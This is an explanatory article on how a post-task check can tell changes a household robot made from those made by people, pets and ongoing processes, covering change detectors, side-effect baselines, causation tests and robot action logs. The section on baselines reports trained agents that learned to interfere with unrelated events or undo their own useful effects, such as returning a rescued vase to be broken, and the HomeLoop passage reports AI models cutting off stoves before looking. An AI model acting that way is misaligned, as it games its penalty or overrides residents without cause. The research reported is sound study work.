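# Telling what a household robot changed from what people, pets and ongoing processes changed

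## Why does it matter who or what changed the room?

A household robot does chores, such as clearing tables, loading dishwashers or mopping floors, in a home where people live. Start-ups have begun to test human-shaped robots for this work, and the experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider adoption to take years. After a task, a household robot can run a post-task check, in which it inspects the room and compares a record made before the task (the before scan) with one made afterwards (the after scan). These scans may consist of photographs, video or a three-dimensional map. The differences between them form a change list, which does not yet include causes. In the next step, attribution, the robot or a person assigns one or more causes to an item on the list.

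A change list alone is a poor guide to what to do next. A scratch on a cupboard door looks the same whether the robot's arm or a child's toy made it. If the arm made it, the arm may well make another, and somebody should check how the robot moves near cupboards. If the toy made it, the robot needs no attention. A large part of the reason for running a check is to find side effects, which are changes that the robot caused and that were not part of its task. But the list also includes changes from exogenous events, meaning events that the robot did not perform, whether a person, a pet or nature was behind them.

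### A kitchen at 13:58 and at 14:32

Take a robot that clears a kitchen counter and loads the dishwasher between 14:00 and 14:30. The before scan dates from 13:58 and the after scan from 14:32. A resident and a cat come and go in the meantime. The change list has nine items:

- a mug is in the dishwasher
- a chair has shifted by 10 cm
- there is broken glass
- the sink is filling under a running tap
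- there is a puddle beside an ice pack
- the oven is now off
- a knife has moved to the table
- a plant pot has overturned
- a burner is lit

The mug matches the task exactly, but a resident could still have put it there. The scans are 34 minutes apart and the task took 30, so a change could also have happened just before the robot started or just after it stopped. Some changes were still in progress at 14:32. The sink was filling, and the scan recorded the water level at that moment, not the final level.

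### What could have caused a change

The robot may have made a change on purpose, because the task required it, or by accident, as when its elbow catches a chair. Robots do create hazards through their own actions, and IS-Bench tests for such hazards in simulated chores. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely, according to *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

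Sometimes a remote operator, a person elsewhere who controls the robot for part of a task, chooses the robot's movements. In MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), people at the headquarters of the robot's maker, Tau, controlled a humanoid as it cleaned a reporter's apartment a few miles away.

Besides the robot, people are an obvious cause of changes in a room. *Tripwire* (2026) places a robot in simulated kitchens with an animated person who gets in its way. In 42 scenes the person moves an object the robot needs for its task, and in another 42 the person changes the state of a kitchen fixture. Comparing scans from before and after would show the person's change together with the robot's own.

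In February 2025, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a recall of about 500,000 electric ranges because people or pets could turn on the front-mounted knobs by accidentally touching them (*LG Recalls Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard*, 2025). If a burner is on, a cat could plausibly have turned it on, at least on some stoves. The notice does not mention robots, but a robot's forearm could presumably bump a knob in the same way.

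A process is a change that continues without anyone acting, such as melting, draining or a timer running down. Someone may have started it, perhaps much earlier. In the simulated house that ElMallah and colleagues built, a pan that reaches its ignition temperature keeps burning even after someone switches off the burner.

Finally, several causes can combine. Suppose a resident leaves a glass at the edge of the counter, and the robot brushes past it and breaks it. Each action is a contributing cause if the glass would have stayed whole without that action. In three of the fixture scenes in *Tripwire*, the person changes the fixture while the robot is using it, and a pair of scans could hardly separate the person's contribution from the robot's.

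### Cause, responsibility and danger

Each item on the change list raises three questions that are easy to confuse: what caused it, who is responsible for it, and how dangerous it is. The range recall shows how they differ. If a cat brushes a knob and a burner comes on, the cat caused the change. Nobody holds the cat responsible, and the recall directs owners to the manufacturer for a repair. The danger is fire, and how serious the danger is depends on what is on the burner and whether anyone is nearby, not on who or what turned the knob.

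Someone who did not touch anything can also be responsible for a change. If a robot breaks a glass because its maker set its grip too strong, the robot caused the breakage, but most people would complain to the maker. An owner who told the robot to hurry might also be partly responsible. Correctly identifying the robot as the cause does not determine who is responsible.

Whether something is dangerous is the most urgent of the three questions, since broken glass cuts feet however it got broken. But the right response often depends on the cause. *HomeLoop* gives a clear example from a related problem, working out what set off an alarm during a live emergency rather than explaining the state of a room after a chore. In its simulated house, the same smoke alarm can go off because a pan is overheating, a pan is on fire, a resident is frying dinner, or the sensor has failed. The right response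 is to switch off the stove if the pan is overheating, to also call the emergency services if it is on fire, and to let the resident carry on if they are just cooking.

ElMallah and colleagues tested six AI models as the robot's decision-maker. Three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, usually switched off the stove or the water main within one simulated second of an alarm, and 39 of their 40 such commands came before the model had looked at an image. Across all six models, 42 failed runs included a forbidden intervention, while 16 lacked a required one. The scoring is harsh on caution because it counts both an interrupted meal and a neglected fire as failures. But the models could have distinguished these cases by looking around the kitchen first, and they didn't.

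### What change detectors report

A robot has to find a change before anyone can attribute it, and research on comparing scans deals almost entirely with finding changes. *SceneDiff* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 350 pairs of videos showing real scenes before and after a change, including 150 pairs from kitchens where people were cooking. Annotators marked the changed objects and labelled each one Added, Removed or Moved. The accompanying detection method fits both videos into one three-dimensional model, divides the images into objects, and flags those whose shape or appearance no longer matches. The benchmark measures how well a detector identifies the changed pixels in each image, the changed objects in each image, and the changed objects in the whole scene. A detector could score perfectly on all three measures without any information about who moved what.

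On the scene-level score, which Wu and colleagues consider the most important, their method reached only 22.8 out of 100 in varied scenes and 10.6 in kitchens. They also asked Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that handles images and text, to name the changed objects. In the kitchens, it made 792 guesses and correctly named 42 of the 327 changed objects. Newer models may do better, but anyone attributing causes will probably have to work from a list that misses some changes and includes things that never changed.

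The benchmark also leaves out changes of state, such as bread becoming toast. That excludes an oven turning off and a burner turning on, and the burner is one of the most worrying items in the kitchen. *Textual Scene Mapper* (Baddam and Tanaka, 2026) tries to detect changes of state by using written descriptions of a room in place of stored images. In ten simulated trials, the method found all ten real changes and raised 71 false alarms, down from 255 with looser descriptions.

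Wu and colleagues' handling of people shows the difference between detection and attribution. When someone walked through the footage, their method listed the person as a moved object, and masking the person out fixed this. Masking is the right fix for a list of changed objects, but it discards some of the best evidence in the video of who or what changed them.

*FOCUS* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for robots that revisit a place repeatedly. For each object on its map, the robot keeps a running estimate of whether the object has persisted, been replaced by a lookalike, or been removed. It uses depth measurements to detect an empty space and compares appearance to detect, say, a box of the same size with a different label. In a small simulated warehouse, the detector raised the score for spotting replacements from 0.20 to 0.84, where 1 would mean finding every replacement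 with no false alarms. In a larger simulated warehouse, it scored 0.50. Xu and colleagues also tested it on data from a real warehouse, but not in homes.

Their method assumes that the scene stays still during each visit and that objects change only while the robot is away. That is reasonable for a patrolling warehouse robot, but in a post-task check it would rule out the robot as a cause from the start. The method also records a moved object as a disappearance and a new arrival, so a shifted chair could become two items that each seem to need an explanation.

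Some items on a robot's change list would be false detections. When nothing in the small warehouse had changed, *FOCUS* still flagged 10.3% of the objects. Xu and colleagues identify one source of error as surfaces that the first scan never captured, which are exposed when an object is taken away and which the detector can mistake for changes. A robot that clears counters may therefore add false items to its own change list even when it does its job properly.

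Other recent systems have similar outputs. *Argos* (2026) marks each pixel as changed or unchanged. *ESI-Bench* (2026) asks an AI model whether someone replaced, removed or added the contents of a box, or left them alone.

For some purposes, a list of changes is enough. Wu and colleagues tidied a table, cluttered it again, and had a robot arm restore it using their detector's list of added and moved objects. The cause of each change didn't matter because nobody wanted to keep any of them, but in the kitchen, the resident may have wanted the knife where it now lies.

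There is a decent argument for keeping causes out of the detection step, because a model that knows the robot's command may report what should have happened instead of what did. In *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy*, Shi, Huai and colleagues (2026) gave an AI model images from before, during and after a robot's action but deliberately withheld the command. Their chosen model correctly judged whether the expected result had come about in 18 of 20 trials. The trials in which it had not come about included both the robot's own failures and cases in which a person had taken the object away, and the correct answer was the same for both. To tell them apart, a later step needs information the detector lacked, including the action log, which is the robot's timestamped record of commands, movements, contacts and who was controlling it.

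*COOL* (2026), a project on robots that learn which object belongs to whom, comes closer to attribution. Besides people and objects, it compares the interactions observed in a room, each stored as a subject, an action and a target. Such a record identifies who or what acted, if the act was observed. However, *COOL* still grades a change in activity alone as minor.

A check that assigns causes can make two kinds of error. It can wrongly clear the robot by blaming something else for a change the robot made, which may leave a hazard in the room with nobody dealing with it. It can also wrongly blame the robot for a change, and the owner may then restrict or repair a machine that was working properly while the real cause continues.

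## When does a change count as caused by the robot?

The simplest rule is to subtract the before scan from the after scan and attribute whatever is left to the robot. In the kitchen, this rule attributes all nine items on the change list to the robot, including the water rising in the sink and anything the resident or the cat moved. It also misses changes that the robot prevented. If the robot had caught a glass rolling off the counter and put it back, the two scans would match.

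Both faults come from comparing the room with the wrong thing. To say that the robot caused a change is to make a claim about how the room would have looked if the robot had behaved differently. The before scan only records how the room looked at 13:58, before anyone else had acted either. A definition of a robot-caused change therefore needs a better baseline, the state of the room used for measuring the robot's effect.

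### Three baselines

Most work on baselines comes from research on training software agents to do a task without side effects. The agent loses points for changing its surroundings, and the designer has to decide which changes count. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, score the agent at each time step t roughly as follows:

r − β · d(sₜ; s′ₜ)

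Here r is the reward for the task, sₜ is the actual state, s′ₜ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets how much that distance costs. They compare three choices of s′ₜ:

- The starting-state baseline, s₀, is the state before the agent did anything.
- The never-acted baseline, sₜ⁽⁰⁾, is the state at time t if the agent had done nothing since the start. The paper calls it the inaction baseline.
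- The one-step baseline, sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, is the state at time t if the agent had acted as it did until time t − 1 and then done nothing instead of its last action. The paper calls it the stepwise inaction baseline.

The number in brackets is the time when the agent stops acting. In a post-task check, s₀ is the scan taken before the task. No camera can record the other two states, because the room was never in them.

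### The sushi belt and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small grid worlds. One is a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt that moves a dish one square after every action. If the dish reaches the end, a hungry person eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can reach it just as fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way.

With the starting-state baseline, an eaten dish counts against the agent, because the dish was there at the start. Under two of the three distance measures, the agents learned to take the dish off the belt before the person could eat it. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Stopping a change that has nothing to do with the agent is called interference. The third measure, which penalized the agent if it could no longer get back to the starting state, avoided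 interference only because the belt made getting back impossible whatever the agent did. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and couldn't affect the agent's choices. With the never-acted and one-step baselines, all the agents behaved almost ideally, because the person eats the dish in the baseline too.

In the other test, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the never-acted baseline, the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and can be penalized at every step. Many of the agents learned to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put it back on the belt to break. This is offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own useful effect to get closer to the baseline. Agents whose penalty counted only irreversible losses didn't do it, since lifting a vase off a belt is reversible and so wasn't penalized.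 No agent with the one-step baseline did it either, because that baseline penalizes each action only once.

The one-step baseline therefore did well in both tests, but it handles delayed effects badly. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is to simulate the future from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing further, and compare the results.

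*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where even this fails. An agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the one-step baseline, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase would break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. With the never-acted baseline, the door would have stayed shut and the vase whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it.

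Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is desirable because opening the door was only a means to the task, whereas saving the vase from the belt was the task itself. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the never-acted baseline, with a task reward that continues while the finished result stays in place, so that the agent has no reason to undo it. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) doubted this solution, partly because many tasks have no single finished state to reward, and called offsetting an unsolved problem. The one-step baseline is still in use. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) chose it for a simulated agent because it doesn't penalize one action repeatedly and gives no penalty for doing nothing.

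The 2020 paper also defines interference exactly. Suppose the agent receives only the side-effect term, with no task reward, and let W(π) be the total it can then expect from a way of behaving π. If π′ is the default, such as doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere whenever some π has W(π) > W(π′), meaning that it can gain from acting even though it has no task. In the sushi world, an agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible interfered in every episode. When Krakovna and colleagues filtered out future tasks that doing nothing would have made impossible anyway, the agent never interfered. In an approximate version that could run in larger worlds, the filter reduced interferences from 0.64 per episode to 0.05.

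### Chaotic rooms and average afternoons

Small differences can grow, so it is hard to define how a room would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that lifting a finger could change the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. In a home, a robot might hold up a resident in the hall for ten seconds, so that she meets the cat in the doorway and drops a plate. The plate would be whole without the robot, but few people would want a post-task check to list the breakage as the robot's work. Naiff and Goel suggest counting only the effects that someone could have predicted, which seems sensible for a household robot too.

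Chaotic environments are a problem for both the never-acted and one-step baselines. Lindner and colleagues explain that nearly every action in them leads to a state far from the baseline, so the penalty can't separate harm from ordinary change. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, deal with this by comparing distributions. Their grid world follows Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, and one altered cell can change a whole region. They run a copy of the world without the agent for as long as the agent's episode lasted, then collect 1,000 further states from both the copy and the world the agent acted in. They then calculate how often each type of cell occurs at each location in the two sets, and how far the cells would have to move to turn one pattern into the other.

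Where the world contains random elements, two sets of 1,000 states with no agent present still differ by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. A measured effect smaller than that could be noise.

This approach suits things that keep changing around a stable average, such as where the cat sleeps or how the cushions lie. If the cushions look about as rumpled as usual, the robot has hardly affected them. The approach doesn't suit a broken glass, because Wainwright and Eckersley's method relies on patterns settling down or regrowing quickly, and a broken glass stays broken. The method also needs something like 1,000 scans of the same kitchen on the same afternoon, which no one has.

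Averaging can also give plainly wrong answers about single events. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a room in which, 10% of the time, a person walks in and knocks over a vase. On average, 0.1 vases would break without the robot. If the robot breaks the vase on a day when nobody comes in, a comparison with that average attributes 0.9 of a broken vase to the robot. If the person knocks over the vase while the robot stands idle, the comparison still attributes 0.9 of a broken vase to the robot, because the outcome and the average are the same.

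Krakovna and colleagues compare what happened with one specific alternative in which the robot didn't act. In a simulator, they do this by fixing the random seed, the number used to generate all chance events. If a person was going to walk in, she walks in whether or not the robot acts. This is the right comparison for attribution, since the question is what happened on this particular afternoon. An average over possible outcomes is useful for deciding whether the robot should keep putting vases where it does. Krakovna and colleagues say they don't know how to fix the seed in practice outside a simulator.

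### Judging a real room afterwards

A post-task check uses these baselines to attribute changes, not to reward or punish the robot, so it creates no incentive to steal sushi or break vases. But the same weaknesses cause attribution errors. With the starting-state baseline, the check attributes everyone else's changes to the robot. The never-acted baseline can make it miss changes the robot caused. Suppose the robot takes the vase off the belt, then puts it back, and the vase breaks. It would also have broken if the robot had never acted, so the check finds no effect, even though the vase was safe until the robot put it back.

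The one-step baseline has to be modified to be useful here, because it leaves out only the robot's last action. If the robot's last action before 14:30 was closing the dishwasher, leaving that out makes no difference to a glass that broke at 14:20. The check has to leave out earlier actions too, one at a time. It also has to specify what the robot would do after the omitted action, because a robot that doesn't put down a glass at 14:10 may put it down a second later.

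"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. It could mean that the robot stood idle in the kitchen or that the household never had a robot. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. Without a robot, the resident might well have loaded the dishwasher herself, and the mug would be in the dishwasher either way. Standing idle is probably the more useful meaning, because it isolates what the robot did that afternoon. It still works badly in the middle of some actions, such as pouring from a kettle, where doing nothing from that moment on means letting the water keep pouring.

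The biggest difference between a home and a grid world is that nobody can check what would have happened in the home if the robot had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect model of their grid worlds and could look this up. Even the newest work on attributing robot failures relies on something similar. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) assumes that an investigator can replay the incident in a deterministic simulator. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes an audit system for groups of robots and AI agents that re-runs each incident without the suspected cause. Exact re-runs require software that behaves identically every time, and the method can't detect influences missing from the agents' recorded messages, such as those of a cat.

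In a kitchen, someone has to use general knowledge to infer what would have happened without the robot. For example, glasses stay where people leave them unless something moves them. Hindsight helps a little, because nobody has to predict events that a camera has already recorded. If the recording shows a cat jumping onto the counter, one can assume the cat would have jumped without the robot too, unless the robot made it jump.

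### The but-for test and the broken glass

Under the but-for test, which lawyers have long used, an act is a cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases, which concern compensation for harm. The never-acted baseline applies the test to everything the robot did at once. Applying it to one act at a time gives a more precise answer.

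In the example of the broken glass in the kitchen, suppose we know that the robot put the glass down near the edge of the counter at 14:10 and the cat knocked it off at 14:20. We set R = 1 if the robot put the glass near the edge, C = 1 if the cat swiped at that spot, and B = 1 if the glass broke, with each variable 0 otherwise. The glass breaks if and only if both R and C are 1, so B = min(R, C). If R had been 0, the glass would have stood further back and the cat would have missed it. If C had been 0, the glass would still be standing at the edge. The robot and the cat both pass the but-for test, and each is a contributing cause.

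The robot's placement of the glass is still a but-for cause, though some people will object that the cat did it because the cat touched the glass last. Courts sometimes excuse an earlier actor when a later event intervenes, but that decides who is liable, not whether the earlier act was a cause. For the household, the robot's part is arguably the more useful finding, because the maker can change where the robot puts glasses, which is more practical than retraining the cat.

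The result depends on the facts assumed. If the cat swept the whole counter clear, the glass would have broken wherever on it the robot had put it, so the robot's choice of spot made no difference. If the robot's motor frightened the cat into jumping, the robot contributed twice, by placing the glass and by frightening the cat, and holding the cat's behaviour fixed would miss the second contribution.

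### Backup causes and joint causes

The but-for test fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome without the first. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later if she hadn't thrown. Her throw therefore fails the test, even though it broke the bottle.

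Suppose the robot's forearm breaks the glass in the kitchen just before the leaping cat would have hit it. The glass would have broken anyway, so the but-for test would wrongly clear the robot, as would a comparison with the never-acted baseline.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, meaning the causes of one particular event, to deal with such cases. In Halpern's 2015 version, X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

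- X and the outcome both happened.
- There is some set W of other facts such that, if one holds those facts as they actually were and changes X, the outcome doesn't happen.
- X contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, Halpern remarks, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

When W, the set of facts held fixed, is empty, this is the but-for test. For the robot's forearm, W contains one fact, that the cat never hit the glass. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the forearm, the glass survives, so the forearm is a cause. The cat is not a cause under the same test, because the forearm did hit the glass, and the glass still breaks without the cat whichever facts we hold fixed.

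It is odd to imagine a leaping cat that misses for no reason, and Ko concedes a similar point about robots. The less realistic the imagined events are, the less weight the verdict deserves. Halpern says he knows of no convincing argument that any definition of causation is the right one, and that one can only show a definition to be useful. For a post-task check, this definition's main merit is that a robot still counts as the cause when it breaks something that was about to break anyway.

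A robot can also produce the same outcome another way when one of its actions is removed. Ko simulates a robot driving at 1 metre per second towards a person 2 metres away, where coming within 0.3 metres counts as the incident. One component of its control software keeps blocking the brakes. Switching that component off for a single step delays the incident by only 0.1 seconds. Switching it off throughout still only delays the incident, from 1.7 to 3.3 seconds, because another component speeds the robot up again whenever it slows. The robot stays clear of the person only if Ko also holds the second component idle, as it was in the original run. Similarly, if one removes the robot's placement of the glass at the counter's edge at 14:10, one must also stop the imagined robot from putting the glass in the same spot a second later.

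Sometimes either of two events would have been enough to cause a change. Suppose the robot spills a jug on the rug and the cat tips over its water bowl, and either spill alone would have soaked the rug. Neither spill passes the but-for test, because the rug would have been wet without it. Halpern discusses a forest fire with the same structure, in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Under the 2015 definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of it. The answer changes if the model also includes the fire's intensity, because the lightning and the match each affected that. The wording of an item on the change list therefore matters. The robot's spill is only part of the cause of "the rug is wet", but it is a but-for cause of "there are two litres of water on the rug".

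Ko and Du and Chen both grade causes with a "degree of responsibility". This is 1/k, where k is the smallest number of things, counting the cause itself, that must be changed or held fixed to make the outcome change. If a robot puts a glass near the edge and the cat knocks it off, the robot and the cat each score 1. If the robot's forearm hits the glass just before the cat would have, the robot scores 1/2, and if ten other things would each have knocked the glass off anyway, it scores 1/11. These scores are not shares of blame and are a poor guide to it, since the robot that struck the glass scores lower than the one that only put it near the edge.

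Finding the causes of a change is manageable once someone has written down the possibilities in a causal model. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method guaranteed to list every actual cause of an event, and it is practical for models with up to 15 variables. A model of a broken glass needs perhaps five. But the method requires the model as input, and building one is the hard part in a kitchen.

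### Things the robot failed to do

Suppose a resident props the front door open, the robot walks past without closing it, and the wind knocks over a vase. Unlike in the trip to the shop, the robot didn't open the door. The door would still have been open if the robot had done nothing, so under both the never-acted and one-step baselines, the robot didn't cause the fall. Both baselines define doing nothing as harmless, so they never count a failure to act as a cause.

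Tong and colleagues tested an agent that can smash a vat to free a person trapped inside. In one layout, an agent with only the task reward and a side-effect penalty left 99.7% of the vats intact and rescued the person 0.3% of the time. When they added a separate term for the person's welfare, the agent rescued the person 99.8% of the time.

The but-for test has the opposite problem, because it counts too many failures to act as causes. If the robot had closed the door, the vase would not have broken, so the robot's failure to close it counts as a cause. But so does the same failure by the resident, the neighbour who saw the open door, and anyone else who could have closed it. The test needs another criterion to decide which of these failures should count.

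Du and Chen's system treats an omission as a possible cause only when a rule registered in advance required the missing action. They tested it on 74 simulated incidents in which a machine strikes a worker during maintenance because nobody issued a required halt command. Their system identified the missing command every time, while a method that removes one recorded action at a time always identified the machine's action as the cause, even though the machine had followed its orders. The correct answers came from the same theory of causation that the system applies, which makes the perfect score less impressive. But the test does show that a method limited to recorded actions can't find an omission.

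When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the rules, the verdict on who was at fault flipped in 69.8% of cases. A household would have to choose its own rules. The resident's open door counts as the robot's omission if the robot has instructions to close outside doors, but not if it has instructions to leave doors as it finds them. A check that reports an omission should therefore include the rule it used.

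### Labels for a check

Four labels cover these cases. The table applies them to versions of the broken glass.

| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sole cause | The robot's action was a cause, and no exogenous event was | The robot's gripper crushes the glass |
| Contributing cause | The robot's action was a cause, or part of a joint cause, along with an exogenous event | The robot puts the glass near the edge and the cat knocks it off |
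| Omission | The robot's actions were not a cause, but it broke a rule by failing to act, and acting would have saved the glass | A resident leaves the glass near the edge, the robot ignores a rule to move it back, and the cat knocks it off |
| Not involved | None of the above | The cat knocks off a glass that the robot never touched and had no duty to move |

"Contributing cause" is slightly broader here than the but-for test, so that it includes the two spills on the rug. "Sole cause" means the only cause among the events that the check considers, since the glass would also have survived on a carpeted floor. The forearm that reached the glass before the cat counts as the sole cause because the cat's leap made no difference. A process that the robot started, such as water running from a tap it turned on, counts as a result of its action. When the facts are uncertain, the check can only give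 a probability for each label.

A robot can also be careless without causing any damage. If it puts one glass near the edge of a table and the cat breaks a different one, the right label for the robot is "not involved", though the owner may still want to know about the first glass. For this reason, Du and Chen's system reports broken rules separately from causes.

The "not involved" label needs safeguards because automated judges seem to underuse it. When Du and Chen gave language models, mainly Qwen2.5, simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, the models named a culprit every time, even though the prompt explicitly offered "NONE" as an answer.

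## What can the robot's action log prove?

To give a change one of these labels, a check first has to establish what the robot did. The action log is the best source for that, but an entry such as "Place mug in dishwasher" may record only an instruction. The mug could have slipped out of the gripper on the way.

### Four layers of record

It helps to sort the evidence into four layers:

- The command layer contains what the robot's software or a remote operator told the robot to do.
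- The movement layer contains where the joints and wheels actually went, according to sensors inside them.
- The contact layer contains what the robot touched and how hard, according to touch sensors or the effort of its motors.
- The object layer contains what happened to the things in the room, and nearly all of it comes from cameras.

Success in one layer doesn't guarantee success in the next. A motor can stall after receiving a correct command. An arm can complete its movement with an empty gripper, and a gripper can close firmly on a mug and still drop it.

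A few commands come with their own confirmation. Shi and colleagues' system, OmniAct, controls lights, an air conditioner and a robot arm. When it switches on a lamp, the device sends back a code reporting success or failure. The arm's movements produce no such code, so OmniAct checks them with cameras. It also uses no force sensors, so it has almost no contact layer.

Entries that name an object can't be fully trusted either. Joint sensors measure angles and can't identify objects, so if the log contains the word "mug", some recognition software assigned that label to an image, and the label could be wrong.

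Two items from the kitchen show how the layers fit together. The details below are what a good log might contain.

| Layer | The mug | The chair |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Pick up the mug and put it in the top rack | Drive from the counter to the dishwasher |
| Movement | The gripper closed at the mug's place on the counter and opened over the rack | The base passed about 3 cm from a chair leg |
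| Contact | The finger sensors registered a load from grasp to release | No entry |
| Objects | The mug is in the top rack | The chair is 10 cm from its earlier position |

### Removing the expected changes

A check can use these layers to shorten the change list before anyone starts looking for culprits:

1. List the changes that each command should have produced.
2. Use the movement and contact layers to see whether the robot carried out the command.
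3. Look for each expected change on the change list. If all four layers agree, mark the item as explained.
4. For every item that remains, work out whether the robot's arm, its base or anything it was carrying passed through the space where the object stood or now stands.
5. If something did, search the log for a contact at that place.

Step 3 removes the mug from the changes still to be explained. The log records the gripper closing where the mug stood, holding something all the way across the kitchen, and letting go over the dishwasher rack where the mug now is, so no resident is needed to explain the move. The scans alone could not rule out a resident having put it there.

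Marking the mug as explained is safer than deleting it from the list, because the logged command accounts only for the mug's location. If the mug also has a new chip in its rim, the chip should stay on the list as a separate item. Step 3 can also reveal an expected change that is missing from the change list. If the log records the robot putting two mugs in the dishwasher but the after scan shows only one, either the detector missed a mug or something happened to it.

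For step 4, software can use the joint angles and the position of the base to reconstruct the swept volume, which is all the space the robot's body passed through during the task. The reconstruction should include whatever the robot was holding, since a tray sticks out further than a hand. It also needs a margin for error. If the robot's estimate of its own position is accurate to within 5 cm, the check has to treat everything within 5 cm of the swept volume as within reach.

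A log offers its strongest evidence that the robot did not change an object when the object was well outside that volume. Even then, it rules out only direct contact. The robot could still have changed the object indirectly, for example by knocking something else into it, spraying water across the counter or frightening the cat.

The log can't rule out that the robot moved the chair. The base passed 3 cm from the chair's leg with a possible error of 5 cm, so the two may have touched. The direction of the shift helps a little. A passing base can push a chair forwards or aside, but it can pull the chair towards itself only if something snags. If the chair has moved 10 cm towards the robot's path and the base has nothing on it that could catch a chair leg, a person sitting down is the more likely explanation. If the chair has moved away from the path, the answer depends on step 5 and the missing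 contact.

### What a missing contact is worth

A missing entry counts in the robot's favour only to the extent that a real contact would have produced one. Let d be the probability that the log would contain a contact if the robot had in fact pushed the chair. Suppose also that the log hardly ever contains contacts that didn't happen. Then finding no entry multiplies the odds that the robot did it by

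1 − d

Suppose there was a 50% chance that the robot moved the chair before anyone checked the log's contact layer, which turns out to be empty. Let d be the probability that the log would show contact if the robot had moved the chair. If d is 0.9, the empty log lowers the chance that the robot moved it to about 9%. If d is 0.3, the chance drops only to about 41%. If the robot has no touch sensors or other means of detecting contact, d is 0 and the empty log provides no evidence, even if it looks complete.

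The value of d depends on how the robot detects contact. Many robot arms have no sensitive skin and rely on their motors instead. Software calculates the torque, or turning force, that each joint should need for the current movement and subtracts it from the torque that the joint actually exerts. It reports a contact when the difference is too large:

|τ_measured − τ_expected| > threshold

Joint friction and an unfamiliar load in the gripper also create a difference, so the threshold can't be very low without making the robot stop repeatedly for collisions that never happened. A touch too light to reach the threshold leaves no entry in the log.

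So d varies from object to object. Sliding a 5 kg chair across a smooth floor takes roughly 15 newtons, about the weight of a 1.5-litre bottle of water. A 150-gram wine glass can tip over at about a third of a newton if the robot's elbow catches it near the rim. The same robot could easily register contact with the chair and miss contact with the glass, so an empty contact layer would be strong evidence that it didn't move the chair but very weak evidence that it didn't tip the glass.

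It also varies across the robot's body, and the hands usually get the best sensors. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes the hands of NEO, a humanoid home robot from the company 1X, as having touch sensing and force control. These would help with the mug but not with a chair that touched the robot's leg or base.

Published accuracy figures for touch sensors can mislead here. Scientific American's *Meet Your Future Robot Servants, Caregivers and Explorers* describes a robot that rubs silk between two fingers and can tell whether it holds one, two or three layers, with more than 98% accuracy. Another sensor, GelSight, can read the tiny letters on the stud of a LEGO brick. In both cases the robot deliberately touches an object with a part built for sensing touch. An accidental bump happens at an unplanned moment, often on a part with no such sensor, so the 98% figure can't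 be used as d. In a separate interview with Scientific American, an expert on training robots called touch technology "far behind cameras" and said it was more expensive and delicate.

The most useful estimate of d would come from testing the actual robot. The maker could have it brush past a chair 20 times, hard enough to shift the chair, and count how many of those contacts appear in the log. If 18 appear, d is about 0.9 for that chair, floor and part of the robot. Without a figure like this, a check should report only that the log shows no contact, because saying that the robot did not touch the chair is a much stronger claim.

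### A flight recorder for robots

Sensor readings, however accurate, can't serve as evidence later if they don't reach the log. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) proposed a standard format for robot logs, modelled on aircraft flight data recorders. They call the recorder an ethical black box because they think using robots around people without one would be irresponsible. They published the document as a first draft, numbered 0.1, to invite comments.

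The box receives data from the robot and sends nothing back, so that it can't affect how the robot behaves. It holds one record about the robot and its maker, one index record, and a long series of operational records with dates and times. An operational record can include:

- the position each motor was told to reach, and the position it did reach
- readings from touch, infrared, acceleration, rotation and temperature sensors
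- sound clips and still images
- typed or spoken commands, and the robot's replies
- a code for each decision the robot made, with a reason if there is one

The draft therefore has fields for commands, movement and contact, but a robot could leave them all out and still comply. Only basic items are required, such as the time and a checksum for detecting corrupted data. The draft's example log, from a small wheeled robot, records the angles the wheels reached, eight infrared readings and a decision to turn left around an obstacle. It doesn't include touch readings or the wheel positions the robot commanded.

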